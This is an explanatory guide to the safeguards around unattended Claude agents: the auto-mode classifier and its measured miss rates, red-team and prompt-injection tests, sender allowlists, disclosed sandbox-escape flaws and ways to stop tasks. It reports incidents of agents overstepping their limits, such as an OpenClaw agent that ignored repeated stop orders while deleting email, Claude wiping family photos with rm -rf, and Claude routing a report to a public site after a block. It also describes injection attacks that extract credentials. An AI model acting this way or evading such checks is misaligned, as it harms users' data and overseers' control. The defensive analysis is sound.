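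Screen control is an exception to the rule about tool results. When Claude uses a browser or the computer in Cowork, the automatic check can see the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. This is hard to avoid, because the check can't tell what a click would do from its position alone. But the screenshot can contain an attacker's text, so the check loses some of the protection it has in Claude Code.

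### "Clean up old branches"

In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to the code. Some exist only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server that colleagues share. Claude listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude could still list the branches, because that only reads information. The deletion is a shell command that changes a shared server, so it goes to the classifier unless an allow rule covers it. The fast filter should flag it, and the reasoning step then compares it with the rules. One built-in rule blocks the deletion of remote branches unless the user has named both the operation and its target. "Clean up" doesn't clearly mean "delete from the server", and "old branches" doesn't identify which ones,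 so the classifier blocks the command.

Claude could then delete only the local branches, or ask the user. If the user replies "delete the remote branches `login-fix` and `old-api`", the block clears for those two because the reply names the operation and the targets. A reply such as "yes, you can delete branches" might not be enough. In a similar example from Anthropic, "you can force-push" doesn't clear the block on a force push (overwriting the shared history) because it doesn't say which branch.

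This matters for people who write short messages on a phone. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so Claude is more likely to guess what a vague request means. Naming the branches in the first message keeps Claude from having to guess and the action from being blocked.

Anthropic's rule for data leaks is stricter. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

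The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, and Claude can't decide for itself that the condition has been met. But the limit can be lost when a conversation gets too long and Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, because the classifier can't enforce a sentence that is no longer there. This is more likely in a session that stays open for days to serve a channel. A deny or ask rule in the settings isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on the conversation.

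### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode when the feature was new. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 attempted data leaks that it generated for the test.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
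| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The reasoning step cut this to about 40, which saves users a lot of annoyance. But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so the share of overeager actions that got through more than doubled.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried different instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of each outweighed the benefits.

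The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to only about 9 misses in 52. Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample, gives a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. A true rate of 9% would produce about 5 misses on average, and a rate of 30% about 16, but 9 misses could plausibly occur by chance at either rate.

The way Anthropic found the 52 actions could also bias the result, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set, and those may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

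In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late November the default was Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers did the check as part of the main model's request. If the servers fail to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### What later tests add

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

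Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of that drop could come from fixing the attacks Apollo had shared, so the result on unseen attacks is more informative. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss 6% plus 2% of the remaining 88%, or just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

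Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, or whether the stricter classifier blocked more harmless work. It also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate for everyday use. The everyday rate could be higher, because the worst result in March came from ordinary overeager actions, where Claude had a plausible reason and the user had said something close to permission. Apollo's attacks may not have tested that weakness much.

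Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share data, and found that manual approval did worse than auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The rate of unrequested harm of severity 7 or above, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity.

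Even if the work were the same in both modes, the percentages would depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each had a serious incident. If the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though serious incidents were equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

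In the manual approval sessions, broad allow rules let some commands run without a person reviewing them, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison is still useful as a check on how people use the two modes in practice, but it can't show how a careful reviewer compares with the classifier.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets a refusal, usually with the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer way without bypassing the block. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next.

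With this approach, Claude can normally find another route when a check mistakenly blocks an action. Such blocks affect 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be a serious nuisance if each one ended a long task. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions from mid-May to early August included at least one block.

Claude could also keep trying until something gets through, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change either number. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, the chance of at least one of three attempts getting through would be 43% (1 − 0.83³). The real chance is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts alike, but the calculation shows why the limit has to be low.

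The fallback needs a user to answer the prompt. If the user is out, the session waits, though a channel with permission relay can forward the prompt to their phone. Relying on a tired or distracted person is risky at this point, because Claude has just tried several things that the classifier flagged as dangerous. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model sent them. Approving the prompted action also turns auto mode back on, so the session can then continue as before.

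Cowork has a similar fallback. After repeated blocks, it starts asking the user about each step. If a Dispatch task reached that point, each unanswered request could hold up the task for ten minutes before expiring.

Claude Code can also run without an interactive terminal, usually from a script. In the March design, such a run ended when it reached the limit. Anthropic now says that the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working, unless the script has its own way of answering prompts. This saves the rest of the job, but it also means the limit no longer stops a misbehaving agent. For overnight scripts, it is worth counting the blocks and ending the run from outside if there are too many.

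### Actions that still need a person

Some actions don't get automatic approval in any mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these for Claude Code:

- Tools that match one of the user's ask rules, and connector tools that an organisation has set to ask.
- Tools that need a person's answer, such as Claude's multiple-choice questions.
- Commands that delete a critical folder, such as the home folder or the whole disk.
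- Certain messages between sessions.
- Some reads outside the working folders, if the user has turned on a setting that blocks them.

In September, the auto mode classifier could approve or block deletions of critical folders. Since version 2.1.281, the terminal instead shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses further deletions of critical folders. This suits an absent user because the command doesn't run and the session doesn't get stuck. But the check covers only the standard deletion commands and can miss some of those, so it doesn't replace a backup.

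Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks for permission the first time Claude uses its file tools outside the working folders, which can hold up the session. The user can answer this prompt before leaving by asking Claude to read a file outside those folders and choosing the option that applies to later reads.

In every Cowork mode, Claude asks before permanently deleting files, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. In the browser, it needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information or grant another service access to an account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also bans some browser actions, including making purchases or financial trades, opening accounts and emptying the trash.

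### Does this cover Cowork and Dispatch?

The October rollout covers Cowork, where Auto mode is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise plans mostly start in Manual mode, and people who last chose Manual in an app keep it there. Cowork also has a Skip mode, with no automatic checks on Claude's actions.

In Cowork's Auto mode, Claude can use a connector tool without the automatic classifier check if the user has set that tool to "Always allow", unless the connector marks it as destructive. Someone who chose "Always allow" for sending email just to stop the prompts has therefore also removed the check from that action. "Always ask" makes Claude wait for a person in every mode, but choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it. Anthropic also says that "Always ask" isn't fully supported in Dispatch yet.

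It is less certain whether Dispatch uses Auto mode. Anthropic says that permission prompts in child tasks behave as they do in a normal Cowork session, but doesn't say which mode a child task starts in. The October announcement covers "most Claude apps" and doesn't mention Dispatch. In spring 2026, thezvi reported in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that users could set Dispatch's permission level for coding tasks and that Anthropic recommended Auto where available. Auto mode is therefore an option for at least some child tasks, but it isn't necessarily on. One way to check is to send a harmless task that would need approval in Manual and see whether the phone shows a prompt.

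Delegation also makes classification harder, because the classifier infers what the user wanted from the user's messages, but a child task gets its instructions from another agent. Anthropic recognised this problem in Claude Code, where Claude hands work to subagents (helpers with their own instructions). Those instructions look like a user's orders to the classifier watching the subagent, so Claude Code checks the assignment before the subagent starts and reviews its work at the end. Anthropic doesn't describe an equivalent check for Dispatch. If there is none, and the Dispatch agent turns "clean up old branches" into "delete these six remote branches", the child's classifier could treat that instruction as specific permission from the user.

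### Sandboxes and bypass permissions

A classifier decides whether an action should run, and a sandbox limits what the action can reach while it runs. In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system restricts where shell commands can write, and the commands have no network access by default. The auto-allow setting lets these sandboxed commands run without prompts.

The sandbox enforces the same limits however the user's request is interpreted. Without network access, Claude can't delete a branch on the server, but it can't make a legitimate push either. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious because each new ability must be configured. In auto mode, Claude can name the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. This makes the sandbox more practical, but network access then depends on the classifier's judgment again.

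Commands in the sandbox can still delete the working folder, so unsaved work there needs a backup. By default, Claude can ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. An allow rule or bypass permissions can approve that retry without a prompt, so the command runs with neither the sandbox nor a user's review. Strict sandbox mode turns off the retry. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so connectors can still send email, and computer use still lets Claude act directly on the programs on the screen.

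Bypass permissions mode removes the classifier and most prompts. Deny rules still block actions and ask rules still prompt, but Anthropic says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions.

| Setup for unattended work | What limits Claude | What happens to an action that needs approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | The classifier | It waits for the user or, in a non-interactive run, doesn't run | The classifier misses some dangerous actions |
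| Sandbox with auto-allow, in Manual | The operating system, for shell commands | It waits for the user | Files in the project are still exposed |
| `dontAsk` mode | A list of actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it | The user has to predict what the task needs |
| Bypass permissions in a container | The walls of the container | Few actions need approval | Anything inside the container is exposed |

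For most people who leave Claude working on their own computer, auto mode with a strict sandbox is a better choice than `dontAsk`. If the classifier wrongly approves a command, the sandbox still limits where that command can write. `dontAsk` is better for a job that repeats the same few steps, such as running a test suite every night.

Anthropic's advice on bypass permissions isn't quite consistent. Anthropic mentions it in the channels guide as an option for unattended use in environments the user trusts, but limits it on the permission modes page to isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. The stricter advice is sounder, since many people trust their own laptop, which is the machine they most need to protect. But a Telegram channel can't work without the internet, so its container needs connections to Telegram and Anthropic, and ideally to nothing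 else.

With Remote Control, the phone app can't switch a session to auto or bypass permissions mode, and it doesn't show when a session is in bypass permissions mode. The user has to choose the mode before leaving the desk.

A container protects the computer it runs on, but not the accounts that Claude can use from inside it. If the container holds a GitHub token with permission to delete branches, Claude can still delete them on GitHub. A read-only token would prevent that in any permission mode.

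## Who can give the agent orders, and what hostile text can do

Suppose Claude deletes a folder on the programmer's computer while the programmer is out. Somebody else may have sent the order, perhaps from a stolen phone. Or the programmer may have sent a harmless request, and Claude then read a file in which an attacker had planted an instruction to delete the folder. Checking who sent a message can prevent the first failure but not the second, since the programmer did send that request.

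### Pairing a chat account with a session

Anyone who knows a Telegram bot's username can write to it. Each approved channel plugin therefore keeps a sender allowlist, the list of accounts whose messages it accepts. On Telegram and Discord, users add themselves to the list by pairing, which Anthropic describes in four steps:

1. The user sends the bot any message.
2. The bot replies with a pairing code.
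3. The user approves the code in the Claude Code session.
4. The channel adds the user's account ID to the allowlist.

The code ties a chat account to somebody who can use the computer. A stranger who finds the bot might get a code too but can't approve it in the session, so the user should approve only a code they have just requested. After pairing, Anthropic tells the user to run one more command so that only their account can send messages. The channel drops messages from anyone who isn't on the list of allowed senders, without telling the sender.

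The iMessage channel doesn't need pairing for the user's own messages. It finds the user's addresses in the Mac's message database and accepts messages from them. The user can allow other people by adding them by hand.

### Why a channel checks the person and not the chat room

If the programmer adds a bot to a Telegram group with seven colleagues, each message has one ID for its sender and another for the group. A channel that checked only the group's ID would let all eight people, and anyone who joined later, give Claude orders. Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID, as its own Telegram and Discord channels do. A developer who tests only in a private chat could miss the mistake, because the two IDs differ only in groups.

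The sender check doesn't keep the conversation private. Claude normally replies in the chat where the question arrived, so the seven colleagues could read an answer that contains a customer's address.

If a channel has permission relay, anyone on its allowlist can also approve or deny Claude's actions. Anthropic doesn't describe a separate list for approvers. If the programmer adds a colleague so that they can ask about test results, that colleague could also approve a shell command. The safest allowlist includes only people the programmer would trust to use the computer unsupervised.

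Channels that receive alerts also need to check the sender, even though a build server has no chat account to check. In Anthropic's longer sample, the channel checks the web request for an approved sender name. The sender supplies this name, so anyone who learned it could use it. This check is enough for a trial on one computer, but a channel that accepts requests from the internet should require a secret shared only with the build server.

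### Dispatch relies on the Claude account

Dispatch takes messages from the owner's Claude account, through the phone or desktop app. It has no sender allowlist, so the owner can't add the wrong colleague by mistake, but anyone who gets into the account may be able to give the computer orders.

Anthropic says Claude accounts have no password of their own, and people sign in on another device with the same email address. Someone who controls the user's email could probably get into the Claude account, so the email account is the most important one to protect.

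Users can add a further check with Trusted Devices, a beta feature that is off by default and that Anthropic now offers to individual subscribers as well as organisations. Each phone, browser or desktop app must enrol shortly after a full sign-in, and the sign-in must be no more than 18 hours old. After that, the user confirms their presence with Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello or a passkey.

Trusted Devices covers Remote Control and what Anthropic calls "Computer access in Cowork". Anthropic doesn't say whether "Computer access in Cowork" includes Dispatch, so Dispatch users can't count on its protection. Even where Trusted Devices applies, someone who takes an unlocked phone an hour after the last sign-in could have 17 hours before the next check. Sessions already running when an organisation turned the feature on have no device check.

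### A stolen phone, account or bot token

| What the attacker has | What it exposes | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| An unlocked phone with the Claude app | Dispatch and Remote Control, if the user has them | Remove the phone from the account's trusted devices to block Remote Control. Quit Claude Desktop to stop Dispatch |
| An unlocked phone with the paired chat app | The channel's session, including approvals if relay is on | Take the chat account off the allowlist, or close the session |
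| The Claude account | The same features as the Claude app, and stored Remote Control transcripts | Secure the email account and remove unknown devices. On a Team or Enterprise plan, an administrator can sign the user out everywhere |
| A Telegram bot token | The bot's identity and its messages | Revoke the token through BotFather and give the channel a new one |

Removing a trusted device cancels its credential immediately, but the device can enrol again after a new sign-in. A thief who can also open the owner's email on the phone may therefore soon get back in. An administrator can use the "Sign out everywhere" button to revoke all of a member's sessions and enrolled devices, which helps when the member can't sign in.

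The transcripts can reveal work that has already finished. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the user's messages, Claude's answers and a record of Claude's tool activity on its servers.

A bot token works like a password for the bot. Anthropic's Telegram setup saves it in a settings file in the user's home folder, where other programs running under the user's account may be able to read it. GitLab says, in an entry about a different product, that someone with a leaked Telegram token can impersonate the bot and take over its access to Telegram. For example, a thief could message the user as the bot and falsely report that the tests had passed. The token alone shouldn't let the thief give Claude orders, because the channel still checks who wrote each message.

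Someone who loses a paired phone on a trip can't easily edit an allowlist on a computer at home. A traveler can prepare for this before leaving by arranging another way to reach the computer, or by asking someone at home to close the session if necessary.

### What an organisation can turn off

On Team and Enterprise plans, owners control several of these features. The defaults below come from Anthropic's pages on channels and Remote Control, and from its guide to Cowork for organisations. Some are stricter for organisations that handle US health records.

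| Feature | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Off | Off |
| Remote Control | Off | Off |
| Trusted Devices | Off | Off |
| Cowork | On | On |
| Cowork in the cloud | On | Off |
| Cowork's built-in browser | On | On |
| "Always allow" for connector tools that can make changes | Off | Off |

Channels are available by default to companies that use Claude Code with API keys from Anthropic's developer console. If a company manages Claude Code's settings centrally, an administrator has to enable channels.

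Turning channels off stops incoming messages, but the MCP server still connects and its tools still work. Claude could still post to Telegram through the plugin, for example. An administrator can also replace Anthropic's list of approved plugins with a shorter one. Even if that list is empty, users can still load a channel with the development option. To block that too, the administrator has to leave the main channels setting off.

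In Cowork, owners can prevent members from using the mode that approves actions automatically. Computer use doesn't work in tasks that members of these organisations start with the "Cowork" option, but it works in the merged version of Claude once an owner turns it on. Employees can connect any folder by default, but administrators can limit which ones they connect on company-managed computers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* lists two more device settings, which block local MCP servers and desktop extensions.

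It is unclear whether organisations have a separate switch for Dispatch. Anthropic describes Dispatch as a feature of individual plans and doesn't list a switch for it in its Cowork guide. But security vendor Harmonic Security's guide *Securing Claude Cowork* reports that Dispatch appeared on a Team plan on 10 September 2026 and that no administrator control was documented. *Configure Claude for your organization*, a guide from another vendor, PromptArmor, lists an "Enable Dispatch" setting. The two vendors may have looked at different versions. An administrator can find out by checking the organisation's settings and the sidebar of a member's desktop app.

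### How text can redirect an agent

A prompt injection works because a language model reads both instructions and information as text. If the programmer asks Claude to summarise an email, Claude has to work out that a command inside the email is part of what it should summarise. Anthropic gives the example of a message that tells Claude to ignore its earlier instructions and transfer $1,000.

According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if Claude can both read material from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could harm the user. For example, if Claude can only read strangers' reviews of a restaurant, a hostile review might spoil its summary, but if it can also send email, the same review might lead it to send someone a private file.

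Remote tasks often meet both conditions, as the competitor report in Anthropic's Dispatch demonstration does. What an attacker could gain depends on what Claude can reach:

- Local files can contain contracts, passwords and customer records. A separate folder for Claude limits how many of them it can reach.
- In services where the user is signed in, Claude acts with the user's identity, so a colleague who receives an email from Claude has little reason to doubt it.
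- On the screen, Cowork's rule about asking before permanent deletions doesn't apply, and a link that Claude clicks can open in an app the user hasn't approved.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says a prompt injection in an ordinary chatbot might leak a conversation, but one in Cowork could also run commands, send messages as the user and schedule itself to repeat.

Anthropic gives a similar warning about Dispatch, in which an agent on the phone controls an agent on the desktop. It says an instruction passed along this chain can lead to real actions on files, services and apps, and that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link "could cascade into actions that are difficult or impossible to undo". It tells users to make sure they trust every app in the chain, understand which files and accounts Claude can reach, and know how to disconnect it.

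The chain also gives hostile text more places to persist. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns that an injection saved in memory or in CLAUDE.md can return every time the agent starts, and that one agent may trust another agent's report more than the original web page. In Dispatch, a child task could read a hostile page and pass its instructions to the Dispatch agent as if they were findings. Anthropic doesn't report that this has happened in Dispatch. Because the thread never resets, a false statement could affect later tasks.

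#### When an approved sender delivers the attack

A sender check doesn't show whether a person wrote a message or pasted text that someone gave them. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by persuading an employee to run a prepared prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send login credentials outside the company. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

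Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would work in such a case, because Claude was following its own user's instructions. Auto mode's ban on sending secrets to outsiders might now stop a repeat, but Anthropic doesn't report running the exercise again. The same thing could easily happen on a phone, where a user can paste a friend's "useful prompt" into Telegram or Dispatch in a few seconds.

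Software can also deliver hostile text by accident. For example, an error tracker approved as a source of alerts may send a report containing text that a stranger typed into a website. Anyone building such a channel can reduce the risk by forwarding only the error's number and location, and leaving out text that visitors can write.

### The Trajectory Labs test

For its August announcement about auto mode, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and tried each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. In each scenario, the agent read text written to make it do something irreversible, such as leak sensitive data or commit financial fraud. The evaluator ran the same scenarios on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

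| Model and setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each model |
| The latest Claude models with bypass permissions | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Full Access | 19.03% |

This is a strong result for the Claude models, but it shows little about auto mode, because so few attacks worked even with bypass permissions that the classifier had almost nothing to stop. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review had a larger measurable effect on the OpenAI model, cutting successful attacks by more than two thirds.

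A score of zero also doesn't rule out a success rate of a few per cent, even for attacks of this kind. Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, so it is safer to count scenarios. If the true success rate per scenario were 4%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no successes in 72 scenarios (0.96⁷²).

The attacks also tested the defences less than a determined attacker might. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on newer ones. The attacks were therefore new to every model in the comparison, but nobody had adjusted them to defeat auto mode. Anthropic reports that, on a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

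Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same simple set of browser tools. It didn't test the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, so either company's full product might do better than its score. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a measure of the underlying models. It also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test. The evaluation used Claude Code, so it is only indirect evidence about Cowork tasks started through Dispatch.

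#### Attacks outside the test

Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

An 80% success rate and a score of zero can both be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks worked, while Rehberger searched for one that would. Rehberger's result is more worrying for a user whose agent reads public web pages, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

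A larger competition tested 13 older models for such weaknesses. According to Gray Swan, which organised it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so Claude's final message in a Dispatch thread isn't good evidence that nothing went wrong.

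### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Attackers can also exploit faults in the software around the model. Researchers have reported several in Cowork and Claude Code, and Anthropic hasn't accepted all of them as security problems.

| Disclosure | What was affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to January 2026, three reports | Claude Code could run code from a project before the user had agreed to trust it | Fixed |
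| January 2026, PromptArmor | Hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker | Fixed |
| July 2026, Armadin | On Windows, an attacker could take control of Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits | Anthropic said it didn't qualify as a security issue |
| July 2026, CVE-2026-7574 | On Macs, another program could tamper with Cowork's virtual machine, and the changes would persist | Users need a version of Claude Desktop later than 1.2278.0 |
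| July 2026, SharedRoot | On Macs, Cowork could read and change files outside the folders the user had connected | No fix specific to Cowork. New versions run in the cloud by default |

PromptArmor published its finding two days after Cowork's release. The Decoder reported that Rehberger had already described the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic confirmed in May that the flaw let data leave through a connection Cowork needed to function, and that Cowork now blocks requests that use an attacker's credentials.

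Armadin reported its finding in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Anthropic rejected it because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That makes it reasonable to rank the finding below an attack that arrives by email, though a virtual machine should ideally still limit the damage. The Mac flaw listed by Rapid7, a security company, also requires a program already running on the computer.

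The SharedRoot flaw matters more for Dispatch. Researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork, sent a short message and watched Claude reach files across the Mac without a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports their estimate that the flaw had exposed about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative".

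Moving Cowork to the cloud avoids this flaw, but Dispatch still runs tasks on the user's computer. The Next Web wrote that people who chose local sessions remained exposed unless they tightened their configuration. Techzine reported that Linux developers patched the underlying fault in mid-June. Neither outlet establishes whether later versions of Cowork's virtual machine include that patch. Updating Claude Desktop is sensible, but a Dispatch user shouldn't assume that the connected folder reliably limits what a task can reach.

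No published vulnerability appears to be specific to Remote Control or to Anthropic's own channel plugins. This is only mildly reassuring, since channels are still in preview and fewer researchers may have examined them. Attackers can also give malicious packages names that resemble a real plugin's. OSV's *MAL-2026-15624* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, identifies a malicious package called `claude-channel-telegram`, published on the code-sharing service npm. It contains no working channel and contacts an outside server during installation. Anthropic distributes its real Telegram plugin through the official collection inside Claude Code, so users don't need to search npm for it.

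## Stopping the agent and checking its work afterwards

Claude can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a user asks Dispatch for slides comparing the company's prices with its competitors', and the computer holds two price lists with similar names. If Claude opens last year's list, the calculations, the chart and the conclusion about who is cheapest will all be based on old prices, but the finished slides will look fine to a user who was out while Claude made them.

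Anthropic describes Dispatch as a tool for work that the user starts and comes back to later, without watching each step. The remaining safeguards are stopping a task that has visibly gone wrong and checking the result.

### Stopping a task from the phone

Anthropic advises Cowork users to stop a task immediately if something feels off, and Dispatch users to know how to "quickly disconnect or revoke access". But it doesn't describe a stop button for Dispatch in the phone app. It also doesn't explain whether a message such as "stop" interrupts a child task or only reaches the Dispatch agent, which may have several child tasks running.

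Stopping a task is easier at the computer. Dispatch's coding tasks appear in the desktop app's Code tab, which has a stop button that interrupts Claude at once. The user can also type a correction, but Anthropic says Claude reads it only when the current action is complete. If that action is a script deleting a thousand files, they could all be gone before Claude reads the correction. Quitting Claude Desktop can end any local task, including office work.

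In a channel, a typed "stop" can take even longer to reach Claude. It waits for the next turn like any other message, and one turn can last for the whole job. Anthropic doesn't describe any special word that interrupts Claude through a channel. With manual approval and permission relay, the user can pause the session by leaving a permission prompt unanswered. Auto mode removes most of these prompts, so the user has fewer chances to pause the session this way.

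Remote Control is better for this. From the phone, a user can stop a subagent or another background task running on the computer. Anthropic also lists `/exit` among the commands that work from a phone, but doesn't say whether it works mid-turn. Someone who plans to rely on a channel could turn on Remote Control in the same session and try `/exit` on a harmless task before leaving.

| Route | From the phone | At the computer |
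|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Send a message, with no documented stop control | Use the stop button for coding tasks, or quit Claude Desktop |
| Channel | Refuse a relayed prompt. Other messages wait for the next turn | End the Claude Code session |
| Remote Control | Stop background tasks, or try `/exit` | End the Claude Code session |

A user with nobody at home to press the button can set up a screen-sharing program before leaving. After any stop, it is worth checking for half-finished work, such as a folder from which Claude had moved only some of the files.

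### If the connection drops

If the phone loses its signal, Claude keeps working on the computer, but the user can't reach it. If the computer loses its connection, Claude can't choose further steps because the model runs on remote servers. A command that has already started can still finish.

With Remote Control, an interactive session keeps trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts. The ten-minute limit applies to the server that the `claude remote-control` command starts. A browser or the desktop app may show "Remote Control disconnected", but Anthropic warns that you can't tell from this message whether Claude is still working. It is safer to assume that Claude is still working.

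Anthropic says that closing the desktop app during a cloud session stops Claude from reaching the files on the computer. Claude could still send an email through a connector.

### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, about three weeks before Dispatch came out, Summer Yue reported that she couldn't stop an OpenClaw agent from her phone. Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

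Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot, in which the agent runs commands to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini it was working on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later exchange in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

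The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to restore them.

Yue blamed compaction, in which agent software shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, though she told people on X that she might have missed something.

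The coverage comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. They are good evidence that the agent ignored her messages, since the screenshots include timestamps. Her explanation is plausible but less certain, because it depends on what happened inside the agent's software.

#### What applies to Claude

Claude Code also compacts long conversations, so a ban that matters belongs in a deny rule and not only in the chat.

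OpenClaw now treats certain phrases as commands to abort a running task when the user sends them on their own. Its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists them, including all three orders that Yue typed and the agent ignored. Users can also choose to have any new message interrupt the current run. Anthropic documents neither option for its channels, so the same words sent through Telegram would presumably join the queue.

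Yue's rule was only an instruction, which the model could lose or ignore, but in Manual mode Cowork's software enforces such a rule unless the user has set the tool for deleting email to "Always allow". Cowork's prompt before permanent deletions applies to files, so it may not cover a message that Claude moves to an online trash folder. Users can also set a tool to "Blocked", which denies it in every mode and is the best choice for any tool the task doesn't need.

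### The deleted family photos

The clearest public report of Cowork deleting someone's files is also from February 2026. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua, Claude asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. Claude then lost a different folder while trying to rename it.

Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes Claude's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on what Claude thought was a separate, empty folder. The folder held 15 years of family photos, more than 15,000 according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, and the command bypassed the Trash.

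Davidov couldn't find the photos in iCloud at first, but he got them back after Apple's support staff told him about a feature that restores files from an earlier point. A synced folder can be a poor backup because a deletion on one device may spread to the others, but in this case the service had also kept older versions.

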